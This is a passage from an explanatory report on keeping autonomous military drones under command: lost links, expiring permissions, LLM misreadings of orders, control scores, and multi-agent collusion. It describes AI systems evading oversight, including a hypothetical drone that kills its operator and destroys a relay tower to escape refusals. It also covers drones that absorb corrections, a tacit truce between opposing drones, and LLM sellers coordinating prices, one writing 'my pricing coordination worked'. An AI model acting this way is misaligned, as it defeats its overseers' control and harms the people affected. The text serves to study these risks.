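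Analysts told the BBC that the Russians had most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, but this is an inference. One of them, Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, suggested that the Su-57 had been relaying signals from a ground base to extend the drone's range. If so, the link had two stages, and either could have failed. But a drone with a working link and a broken control surface could also have flown towards Ukrainian air defences, and it would have looked the same from the ground.

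There is better evidence that the Russians had no less destructive way to stop the drone. The S-70 was a rare prototype. The BBC put the number built at four, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims* put it at two. An air force would hardly shoot one down if it could call it back. If the Russians shot it down to keep it out of enemy hands, they failed, because the wreckage fell on Ukrainian-held ground.

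A fighter pilot can chase one very large drone, but nobody could chase a thousand small ones, so a large force depends much more heavily on its standing instructions.

### What a vehicle can do when the link fails

There are four basic instructions, each with a military cost and a danger:

| Instruction | Military cost | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | An enemy can end the mission by jamming | The enemy may follow the vehicle home, and jamming may also block the navigation signals it needs |
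| Wait for contact | The vehicle burns fuel and makes an easy target | An armed vehicle may run out of fuel over a town |
| Continue the mission | None, as long as the order is still right | The attack goes ahead even if civilians arrive or a ceasefire begins |
| Disable itself | The force loses the vehicle | It may fall on people, or somebody may trigger the mechanism by mistake |

Fox News' *Single keystroke nearly self destructs unmanned navy copter* reports that an operator's headset accidentally started the self-destruct procedure on another Fire Scout. The procedure takes several steps to complete, and the aircraft survived.

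The best lost-link instruction can also change within seconds. In August 2023 an MQ-9 had just touched down normally when its ground station lost the uplink, according to the US Air Force accident report. The pilot had already moved the throttle to idle. The aircraft's lost-link logic aborted the landing and began to take it up again, leading to an accident that cost $21.5 million. Investigators blamed the lost uplink and the crew, who had not carried out the procedure for an aborted landing or checked the throttle and pitch settings. They did not list the lost-link logic as faulty. Aborting a landing is a sensible response to a lost link, but when the link returns, the crew's controls have to match what the aircraft is doing.

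### The Two Generals problem

Confirming messages does not remove the need for standing instructions. Even if the weapon confirms every order and the commander confirms the confirmation, both sides cannot be certain they agree when messages can be lost. Computer scientists have proved this using a puzzle about two generals.

The generals' armies are on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack together they win, and if only one attacks it loses. They have no plan to attack until they agree on one, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, show that they can never safely attack, even on a night when every messenger gets through:

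1. General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. A cannot tell whether it arrived, so A cannot attack yet.
2. General B receives it and sends a confirmation. B knows that A will hold back until the confirmation arrives, and cannot tell whether it has. B cannot attack either.
3. A receives the confirmation and confirms that. Now A knows that B has the plan, but B is waiting for A's latest message, and A cannot tell whether that one arrived.
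4. The same doubt follows every further message, because whoever sent the latest one does not know what became of it.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough, by induction on the number delivered before the attack. Zero is not enough, because B would know nothing of the plan. Now suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if the enemy had captured the messenger. Since the scheme guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general must also attack in that case, without having received the message. So k messages are enough, which contradicts the assumption.

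Halpern and Moses prove that neither general can ever attack, even if the scheme only has to guarantee that whenever one attacks, the other eventually will.

Stopping a weapon is often easier than coordinating an attack. Suppose troops must not enter a village until the drones have stopped attacking it. The drones can stop as soon as the order arrives, and the troops can wait for the drones to confirm that they have stopped. Two messages are enough to make this safe, because if the confirmation is lost, the troops only wait longer than necessary. The generals' problem arises again when both sides have to act at the same time, for instance if the enemy would recover during a pause in the attack unless the troops were already moving.

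A stop order may also never arrive. If a channel can lose every message, nobody can prove that the order will always get through. Engineers can at best prove that the weapon stops if the order reaches it. Repeating the order helps against random losses, but not against a jammer that blocks the whole channel. If each of ten copies independently has an even chance of arriving, all ten are lost only about once in 1,000 attempts.

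### Permissions that expire

The same paper explains why a time limit avoids the problem. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that messages sent over an unreliable channel cannot make a fact common knowledge unless it would have become so without them. But if everyone shares a clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge, without any messages, that it is five o'clock.

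A commander can therefore give a weapon permission to attack that expires after a fixed time, and renew it for as long as the attack should continue. To stop the weapon, the commander stops renewing the permission and waits for it to expire. Jamming cannot prevent this, because the weapon does not need to receive a signal to stop.

Suppose that the permission lasts 60 seconds and the drone flies at 50 metres per second, or 180 km/h. If the link fails just after a renewal, the drone can travel

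50 m/s × 60 s = 3,000 m

before its permission runs out. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in mid-air, so it still needs an instruction for what to do next, such as flying home. The 3 km is how far it can travel while it may still attack.

The exact bound is a little larger:

distance ≤ v × (L + e + s)

Here v is the speed, L is the length of the permission, e is how far the vehicle's clock may be behind the commander's, and s is how long the vehicle takes to comply. If the clock is five seconds behind and the vehicle takes ten seconds to comply, the 3 km becomes 3.75 km.

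Ordinary clock errors add little distance. The error in the Patriot's clock at Dhahran would add about 17 metres. Deliberate interference is more serious, because many drones take their time from GPS. If an enemy broadcasts a false signal that sets the clock back by ten minutes, the drone can travel another 30 km before its permission expires. The drone could instead count 60 seconds from the moment each renewal arrives, which needs no shared clock. But an enemy could then block and record a renewal and revive the permission by playing it back an hour later, unless the drone had some other way to detect that the message was old.

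The bound also assumes that the vehicle obeys the time limit. The Fire Scout covered 23 miles (37 km) in roughly 20 minutes, an average of about 31 metres per second. At that speed, a working 60-second limit would have held it to less than 2 km. However, the code for responding to a lost link failed on that flight, and an expiring permission depends on the same kind of code. Such code is a promising candidate for proof because it can be small and its specification is short: no attack may begin more than 60 seconds after the last valid renewal.

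As with the toy weapon, the price is that jamming can disable the force. Longer permissions make that harder, but they also let the weapons go further after their commander has lost them:

| Length of permission, and of the jamming needed to outlast it | Distance travelled at 50 m/s |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 km |
| 1 minute | 3 km |
| 10 minutes | 30 km |
| 1 hour | 180 km |

If one jammer covers the whole area, every vehicle there loses its permission within the same minute. A thousand drones could break off an attack together, which might be what the enemy wanted. For a commander whose troops depend on those drones, this may be worse than a few attacks that nobody could call off.

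### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have responded to jamming by building drones that can continue their missions after losing contact. Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can finish an attack after Russian jamming has cut off the operator, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). Most of these drones seem to be autonomous only at the end of the flight. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that in June 2026 pilots still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch to the target.

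The danger depends largely on how long the last stretch takes. A drone that steers itself for 20 seconds towards a tank its pilot has chosen is much like a guided missile. In InternetUA's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), the military expert Oleksandr Kovalenko describes a longer version, in which the operator flies the drone to an area and the drone then searches for a target by itself. He expects operators to remain necessary for some time. He warns that if a drone had to fly 200 km alone, an error could make it a threat to friendly troops or civilians. At 50 metres per second that flight would take over an hour, so an expiring permission would have to last at least as long.

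Some drones may already fly without a control link. After a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, hit a Ukrainian facility, the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov reported that it carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. He expects navigation, target selection and the attack to become fully autonomous, according to Litnarovych (2026), in *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*. Nobody can call off such a drone by radio, but its builders could still use an onboard timer to end its attack after a set time.

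President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). The Pentagon wants its single-operator drone software to work while disconnected, so vehicles may spend much of a mission acting on the software's interpretation of the last order they received.

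## Misread orders: the Pentagon's single-operator drone software of 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one person direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles in plain English. Such software can run without a fault and still interpret an order in a way the commander did not intend.

### The prize challenge

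The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, launched the challenge on 13 January with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, DAWG is the successor to Replicator, which set out to buy thousands of small drones and missed an important delivery goal. DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, wanted people to give commands in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", without clicking through menus.

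Companies had to supply only software, and it had to work with existing military vehicles with little modification, NextGenDefense reported. The challenge had five phases over six months, and the later ones included finding and attacking targets, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. A company that failed one phase could not enter the next.

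The guidance for companies also dealt with lost links. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes a requirement that the software work under "intermittent connectivity", and a warning that it may eventually have to run without cloud access. The software must also give operators a realistic picture of which vehicles they can reach and what the others are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". This requirement is sensible because a commander who wrongly believes an order got through has no reason to send it again.

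The people in charge changed during the year. On 1 July the Pentagon placed DIU, DAWG and its other drone programmes under a single manager who reports to the deputy secretary, according to Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). By November Major Zack Laser's team was leading the work on the orchestrator. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who spoke for the team, is also chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, which is setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command, and he reports directly to Hegseth, according to Vincent. The new command may therefore run much of its fleet through this software, though the Pentagon has not announced that.

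In its latest announcement, on 19 November, the Pentagon described software for tasking, managing and understanding vehicles of many types, but named no winner and gave no error rates, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The challenge had already run past its planned six months, and the Pentagon will publish the results when it is complete. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how often any of the entries misread an order.

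The public demonstrations came from other projects. In a Pentagon experiment called Swarm Forge on 8 January, a lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that one person had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Scout AI (2026) released a video of its own orchestrator directing a ground vehicle and several aircraft from a plain-language objective. The video shows that the approach can work on real hardware at least once, but footage chosen by the company doesn't show how often it fails.

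Some defence officials want to limit generative AI to translating commands and not let it control the drones' behaviour. OpenAI accepted a similar limit. Its technology would turn spoken commands into digital instructions and would not be involved in targeting, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review.

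The limit protects less than it seems to, because the language model can still, in effect, choose the target by mistake. For example, a commander might say "the truck by the bridge" and the model might pass on the coordinates of the wrong truck.

### From speech to a moving vehicle

Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes research on underwater vehicles in which one operator states an intent and a supervisory program generates the tasks, assigns the roles and coordinates the team. An orchestrator that takes spoken orders needs at least five steps and can go wrong at each.

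One of the sample orders in the Pentagon's guidance tells vehicles to "hold position, conserve battery, and wait for further tasking" unless a threat crosses a boundary called Line Bravo. Another tells "crafts 1-5" to take up a formation. The misreadings below are invented, but they show what each step can do to orders like these:

| Step | What the software does | A possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
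| Speech to text | Writes down the words | "Crafts one to five" becomes "crafts one, two, five" |
| Text to intent | Works out what the commander wants | It takes "unless a threat crosses" as permission to attack, when the commander wanted a report |
| Intent to task list | Divides the work into jobs | To conserve battery, it switches off the sensors that would detect the threat |
| Allocation | Gives each job to a vehicle | A replacement vehicle receives the guard job but not the order to hold |
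| Vehicle | Matches the job to what its sensors show | Jammed navigation shifts Line Bravo by 200 metres, or a tractor counts as a threat |

The second misreading arises because the order specifies when the waiting ends but not what happens next. Soldiers would work out the next step from their rules of engagement and that morning's briefing, but software can do so only if someone has given it both.

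Small error rates add up along the path. If each step is right 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the whole path is right

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

of the time, so about one order in ten goes wrong somewhere.

The software could catch misread orders by checking its interpretation with the operator. Scout AI's system confirmed the order before it moved any vehicles, according to NextGenDefense. Repeating an ambiguous order in the same words confirms only that the software received it correctly, so a confirmation that states the consequence would be more useful, for instance that drone 3 will attack any vehicle that crosses the line and will not ask again first.

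This remedy fails when the operator is out of reach. According to Breaking Defense, one of the main technical challenges is adapting a plan to new information without stopping to ask the human for instructions. If something crosses Line Bravo while an enemy is jamming the radio, the software has to choose an interpretation of the order by itself. It could always choose the one that allows the fewest attacks, but then a formation guarding troops might let an attacker drive past. It's much better to find the ambiguity before the vehicles leave, while the commander can still clarify the order.

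### One order, four formulas

Even an order as simple as "Do not engage until I authorise" has at least four plausible readings in temporal logic. Below, "engage" is true whenever a drone attacks anything, and "authorise" is true whenever the commander authorises any attack. "Engage(x)" and "authorise(x)" refer to one particular target, x.

1. Strong until: (¬engage) U authorise
2. Weak until: ((¬engage) U authorise) ∨ □¬engage, where ∨ means "or"
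3. Per target: for every x, ((¬engage(x)) U authorise(x)) ∨ □¬engage(x)
4. Per target, with revocation: for every x, □(engage(x) → (¬revoke(x) S authorise(x)))

As with the toy weapon's first rule, the strong version fails if the authorisation never arrives, so a proof would have to assume that the commander will give it. The formula is also a poor goal for an automated planner, because a planner searching for a way to make it true will treat the authorisation as something to obtain.

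The weak version removes this problem, but both versions restrict the drone only up to the first authorisation. If a commander authorises an attack on a truck, both allow the drone to destroy the truck and then attack a bus.

| Events, in order | Strong until | Weak until | Per target | Per target, with revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No authorisation and no attack | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
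| Authorise truck, attack truck, attack bus | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Authorise truck, revoke truck, attack truck | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

Suppose engineers prove that the drone's software satisfies the weak-until reading of the order. The proof is valid, but the drone can still attack the bus because the commander had a different reading in mind. An official could sincerely describe the drone as mathematically proved not to engage until authorised.

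The fourth formula is the closest to what most commanders would mean, and it still has a hole. Under the definition of "since", a revocation cancels an authorisation only if it comes later. If the software works in steps of one second and both arrive within the same second, the formula lets the drone attack. The repair is to count an authorisation only when no revocation arrives with it:

□(engage(x) → (¬revoke(x) S (authorise(x) ∧ ¬revoke(x))))

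Here ∧ means "and". The formula does not address some other questions. If a truck and a bus pass each other and the tracking software swaps their labels, the drone attacks the bus without breaking any rule about "truck". "I" might mean the person who spoke or whoever is in command an hour later. "Engage" might or might not include flying towards the target.

Commanders can choose between such readings without knowing temporal logic. A program can search for a sequence of events that one formula allows and another forbids, then ask the commander whether it should be allowed. For example, it might ask whether the drone may attack the bus after the commander authorises an attack on the truck. The answer rules out at least one formula. This works only for readings that a person or program has already written as formulas.

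### How often language models get the logic right

Language models could write the formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on 15 requirements from seven real software specifications. Each model tried each requirement five times, starting afresh each time, which produced 450 formulas. The researchers judged by hand whether each formula had the right meaning. About a quarter of the formulas were wrong, and the models' success rates on a single attempt ranged from 63 percent for GPT 5-mini to 83 percent for GPT 5.2.

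The models did best when the wording matched the logic. They were right on 97 percent of attempts at a simple "until" requirement, and on every attempt at a harder one with several stopping conditions. They should therefore handle the grammar of "do not engage until I authorise" well, though the benchmark did not test whether they would detect other ways to read the order.

They did worst on permissions and exclusions. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, EMCON and HERO (in naval usage, restrictions on radio emissions and precautions against radio waves setting off weapons). Only 17 percent of attempts were right. A typical wrong answer, simplified here, was

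□((¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO) → override permitted)

This looks reasonable, but it covers only the times when neither condition applies. During EMCON the "if" part is false, and logic counts an "if … then" statement with a false "if" part as true whatever else happens. So the software could permit the override during EMCON without breaking the formula. The missing rule is

□((EMCON ∨ HERO) → ¬override permitted)

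Another requirement was that only the person who started a call could talk, while everyone else could only listen. The models got 27 percent of attempts right. They often failed because they wrote a rule for the speaker but not for the listeners, or the reverse.

These failures matter more for weapons than the average does, because rules of engagement are mostly permissions and exclusions. "Drones may engage except near the school" has the same form as the override rule, and "only the lead drone may fire" resembles the rule about the call. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 errors that could make a formula true when the system had broken the original requirement, in which case a model checker would report success.

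Repeating the translation and taking a vote would not have fixed the override rule, because four of the six models got it wrong all five times. For rules where attempts do vary, someone still has to recognise the right one, and Newcomb and Ochoa point out that this person would probably need to know some temporal logic. Their sample is small, and the percentages are probably too low for an orchestrator built today because newer models have overtaken all six. The contrast between "until" rules and exclusions is likely to last longer than the scores.

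A formula with the right logic is useless if its terms refer to the wrong things. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with thousands of sentences built from 43 patterns and set in a warehouse, a traffic system and a search-and-rescue mission. The paper separates finding the phrases that describe actions or conditions, translating the logic that connects them, and grounding, which means matching each phrase to something in the robot's world. In one warehouse sentence, "long chair" has to be matched to the object labelled as a bench in the robot's world.

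Earlier benchmarks often reported accuracies above 90 percent, but many of them skipped grounding or supplied the answers in advance. English and colleagues found that existing systems handled the phrases and the logic well but struggled with grounding, and accuracy fell severely when a system had to do that step too. These tests limited the robots' worlds to short lists of known objects and actions. Grounding is harder on a battlefield, where the truck by the bridge may have moved or there may be two bridges.

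The search-and-rescue sentences also included a deliberately ambiguous word, "avoid". It is usually a logical instruction that something must never happen, but in this setting it was also the name of an action the robot could perform. "Avoid the gas leak" might therefore be a rule for the whole mission or a manoeuvre to carry out once. An order to avoid a village is ambiguous in the same way.

Researchers disagree about how to score translations of a sentence that has two reasonable meanings. *LTLGuard* (2026), which describes a system that adds grammar checks and retrieved examples to small language models, notes that an earlier evaluation accepted only the meaning its expert had intended and counted other plausible readings as wrong. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which covers statements about what groups of agents can bring about, requires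 a translation of an ambiguous sentence to include every admissible reading. Weapon software should apply both standards at different moments, first offering the commander all the readings and then acting only on the one the commander meant.

Another approach is for the software to measure its confidence and refer to a human when it is low. English and colleagues describe one such system, ConformalNL2LTL, which Wang and colleagues released with 1,000 robot tasks. It translates a command piece by piece and passes the decision to a human if its statistical confidence in a piece falls below a chosen threshold. An orchestrator could use this before launch, but a drone cut off by jamming can't reach a human.

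None of these experiments used military orders. Even *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which draws on 218,871 pairs of requirements and formulas, covers thirteen fields, including aerospace and robotics, but not military command. The Pentagon's challenge may have produced the first large set of results on spoken orders to armed vehicles, which is a good reason to publish the error rates along with the winners' names.

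### Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment

In 2023 reports spread that an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator in a US Air Force simulation. They came from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who worked on AI testing for the Air Force. In his story, a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes refused permission. The drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. After its trainers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the refusals.

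The Air Force called the story of a rogue drone targeting humans a "hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). Because the event never happened, even in simulation, the story is not evidence about how any real drone behaves, but it does help distinguish a misread order from a badly chosen objective.

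Suppose a drone earns one point for each site it destroys, and the operator forbids attacks on three of ten sites. A drone that obeys scores seven, and one that kills the operator first scores ten. If the trainers subtract 100 points for killing the operator, the drone can still score ten by destroying the tower that relays the operator's orders. The drone interprets every refusal correctly, but it loses a point by obeying each one, and the scoring doesn't reward obedience.

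Better translation would not help with a drone that has the wrong objective, because it could already repeat its orders back perfectly. The drone that attacked the bus, however, was following the order as its software interpreted it, and a clearer order would have stopped it. An engineer can tell the two failures apart by explaining to the system what the commander meant. If the explanation fixes the behaviour, the software had misread the order. If the system understands the explanation but looks for a way around it, the objective is at fault.

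Hamilton's story also depends on the drone being free to attack unless somebody refuses. Under the fourth formula, it may attack only targets that the commander has authorised. A dead operator cannot authorise a target, and neither the operator nor the tower was an authorised target. If engineers had proved that the drone's software obeyed this formula, and the drone could not forge an authorisation, the proof would have ruled out both attacks in the story, however badly the trainers had chosen the points.

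The bad objective would remain, though. A drone that scores only for authorised attacks can gain points by obtaining more authorisations, for instance by reporting a bus as a missile launcher. The commander would then have authorised the attack, so the formula would hold throughout. Preventing this requires a second specification, for the reports that reach the commander. This specification is harder to write for a group of drones, because together they could mislead the commander even if every report were true.

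## Drones that act together against their commander: an eight-drone scenario

Eight drones are watching a river crossing, and each reports an armed truck near the bridge. All eight reports are true, but the drones are looking at the same truck, so a commander who adds the reports together will prepare for a column of eight. The error comes from combining the reports, since no drone has a fault or has misread an order.

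Coalitions cause the same kind of trouble, which researchers usually call collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) uses the word for any undesired cooperation among AI agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "colluding" for a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent. An engineer can therefore look for coalitions without first deciding whether drones can have intentions.

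### Six failures and one score

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, describes six failures that arise when military agents run on language models or similar software. Older automation mostly lacks them, since a drone that only follows waypoints has no instruction to misinterpret. Each failure has its own measure:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent gives an order a meaning the operator did not intend | How closely its interpretations match the intended ones |
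| Correction absorption | The agent acknowledges a correction but hardly changes its behaviour | Actual change divided by intended change |
| Belief resistance | The agent's own evidence outweighs the operator's judgement | Largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on any key question |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small actions add up to something nobody can undo | Share of an "irreversibility budget" still unspent |
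| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | Time since the last confirmed check-in |
| Cascade severance | Agents react to one another until the operator loses the group | Share of agents that answer test commands correctly and keep to their orders |

Interpretive divergence is the misread order under another name. Cascade severance is the only failure on the list that needs more than one drone.

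Sahoo scales every measure so that 1 means full control and 0 means none, and takes the lowest as the Control Quality Score:

score = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander monitors the drones more closely, and between 0.4 and 0.6, they may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, they suspend all attacks and need permission for each action. Below 0.2, they enter a preset safe state, such as returning to base. Software outside the drones' own planning enforces these limits, much as a runtime monitor would.

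The irreversibility budget bears most directly on coalitions. Reading a database uses no points, while sending a weapons release authorisation uses one. In Sahoo's example, each of eight drones may use 5 points, which would allow 40 in all, but the group may use only 25, so the drones can reach the shared limit even if each stays within its own.

### The river crossing

Sahoo's eight drones carry out surveillance over a contested river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data suggesting a valuable target nearby, and three drones add the target to their world models with high confidence. Five minutes later, the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three deceived drones comply. The third, which has gathered more of the false evidence, acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time away from the target area.

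The commander then resets that drone's contested assessments to neutral and has it rebuild them from verified sources. An audit identifies the bad feed so that the other drones stop using it.

| Minute | Event | Lowest measure | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mission starts | Correction, 0.92 | 0.92 | Normal |
| 23 | Three drones accept false data | Belief, 0.64 | 0.64 | Closer monitoring |
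| 28 | One drone partly obeys | Belief, 0.58 | 0.58 | Reversible actions only |
| 33 | Commander resets the drone | Budget, 0.71 | 0.71 | Closer monitoring |
| 45 | Drones check in | Not stated | 0.86 | Normal |

Sahoo invented these numbers to illustrate the method, and accepts that the measures still need calibration against real data. The scenario is no evidence that the score would work on real drones, but it does show why Sahoo uses the lowest of the six measures as the score. Their average at minute 28 is 0.78, which would have led only to closer monitoring.

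The arithmetic is also inconsistent, because the target value changes during the scenario. The correction measure is the ratio of actual to intended change, divided by this target. At the start, a ratio of 0.92 gives a measure of 0.92, so the target must be 1. At minute 28, a ratio of 0.4 gives 0.67, so the target must be 0.6. At minute 33, a ratio of 0.88 gives 0.88, so the target is 1 again. With a target of 1 throughout, the score at minute 28 would have been 0.40 instead of 0.58, at the edge of the level where the drones suspend all attacks.

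The scenario's figures for the budget measure are also inconsistent. The final score is the minimum of all six measures, so a score of 0.86 requires the budget measure to be at least 0.86. But the budget measure had fallen to 0.71 by minute 33, and because spending only accumulates, it cannot recover unless the commander tops up the budget. The scenario mentions no top-up.

The swarm measure stays at 1.0 throughout, even though one of the eight drones was not keeping to its orders at minute 28. By Sahoo's own definition, it should have dropped to 7/8, or about 0.88. Even that would not have triggered the alarm, which sounds below 0.7. Two disobedient drones would give 0.75, so it would take three, which give 0.63, to trigger it. The measure also assesses each drone separately. If all eight answer their test commands and keep to their individual orders, it stays at 1.0 whatever they are doing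 as a group.

Sahoo points out that an enemy could attack the score itself by spoofing signs of bad behaviour, which could make the commander isolate healthy drones or wipe accurate information from their memories. The enemy would be using a safety feature to disable the force, as it would by jamming weapons with expiring permissions.

### Routes to a coalition

At the river crossing, three drones turned toward the same non-existent target because they had the same bad data. This is the simplest way for drones to end up acting together against their commander. The drones did not need to exchange messages, and the enemy had to corrupt only one source.

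Mutual defensive reactions are harder to foresee. In Sahoo's account of cascade severance, one compromised drone behaves strangely, and its neighbours respond by becoming harder to correct, which makes them look strange to their own neighbours. Suppose eight drones fly in a ring, and each stops accepting relayed orders as soon as either neighbour behaves oddly. Refusing orders is itself odd behaviour, so one hacked drone sets off two others, they set off two more, and after four rounds all eight are refusing orders. If a drone reacted only when both neighbours behaved oddly, the same hacked drone would set off none of the others. Sahoo sensibly proposes that drones report the anomaly and leave the decision about defences to the operator or a coordinating agent the operator has authorised, but this requires a working communications link.

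A shared model or objective can also make drones act alike without any contact with one another. Copies of one program tend to make the same choice in the same situation, even when the program has no defect. If the drones score points for confirmed targets, all eight may classify a tractor as a missile launcher, and the operator would see eight confirmations that wrongly appear independent.

The drones could also act against their commander by tacitly cooperating with enemy drones. If drones on both sides have instructions to preserve themselves, and both sides lose fewer aircraft when they keep apart, they could settle into a truce that neither headquarters ordered. Soldiers did this on quiet stretches of the Western Front in the First World War. A commander can rewrite the software of every drone in their own force but not the enemy's. Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction in civilian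 settings, where an organisation can intervene across the whole system when it governs every agent, but not once other organisations' agents take part.

### Sellers that learn not to compete

Much of the evidence on unplanned cooperation comes from simulated shops. Two sellers who compete fully end up at a competitive price, where neither can gain by changing its own price alone. Both earn more if they keep prices high, but each could then gain by undercutting the other. The simulations test whether AI sellers reach high prices without being told to.

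*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that AI agents can keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Two GPT-4 agents each set prices for a different firm over 300 rounds. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales, and kept notes from round to round. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, neither of which suggested cooperation. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were lower with the one that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. With the other, which simply repeated the goal of long-run profit, profits came close to what a monopolist would have earned.

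The agents' notes contained warnings about price wars, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the warnings affected prices. They rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the runs continue. Prices were then substantially higher. The main result also held with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

This cooperation breaks down fairly easily. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran a similar market with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and changed one thing at a time:

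| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A difference in size did not help, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed it.

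The information agents can see matters at least as much. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every sale. Agents that saw the full history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every round still kept prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and updated only every 25 or 50 rounds gradually lowered their prices towards the competitive level. In separate tests that changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects.

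The other side does not have to be intelligent. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a simple rule that raised its price one step after a round with a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. From the third round, the model matched the rule's price. Both then made sales every round, so the rule kept raising its price, and by round 21 both had reached the maximum price.

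In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents selling several goods also cooperated by dividing the market between them. Agents that can talk to each other may propose a deal. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common prices to rival agents in a vending-machine simulation by the company Andon Labs, and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

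### From prices to weapons

The pricing results provide little evidence about whether drones would turn on their own commander, because the sellers made money for their owners, as intended, at the customers' expense. The military counterpart is a truce between opposing drones, and even that would roughly follow the commander's order if the drones had been told to preserve themselves.

Pricing agents also play hundreds of rounds and see the result of each. An attack drone that destroys itself on its first target has no later round in which to reward or punish other agents. Patrol drones that meet the same enemy drones along the same front every day are much more like the pricing agents.

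Central direction may make a tacit truce more likely than it would be between loose crowds of drones. In Keppo's results, two patient sellers cooperated well, but cooperation had almost vanished with five. Each seller was an independent decision-maker, so the comparable number for swarms is how many programs make decisions, however many drones they control. If one program plans for a thousand drones on each side, there are only two players.

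A commander cannot easily copy the remedies. Hiding the opponent's behaviour lowered prices, but a weapon that cannot see what the enemy is doing is not much use. Mixing different algorithms is more promising and would also reduce shared defects, but the commander would lose the convenience of running the same code everywhere. The experiments establish that agents can coordinate when their only channel is their visible actions, and that small changes to their instructions or data can start or stop the coordination. The percentages cannot be assumed to hold for weapons.

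### What a group of drones can force

Drones could come to act together against their commander in many ways, so an engineer would like a guarantee that covers all of them. One approach is to ignore the cause and work out what the drones could achieve if they acted together.

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, provide a language for this. They model a system as a game. At every step each player chooses a move, and the moves together determine what happens next. If A is a set of players, then

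⟨⟨A⟩⟩ ◇p

means that the players in A have a strategy that makes p true sooner or later, whatever everyone else does. (◇ means "now or at some later moment".) The property an engineer might want is

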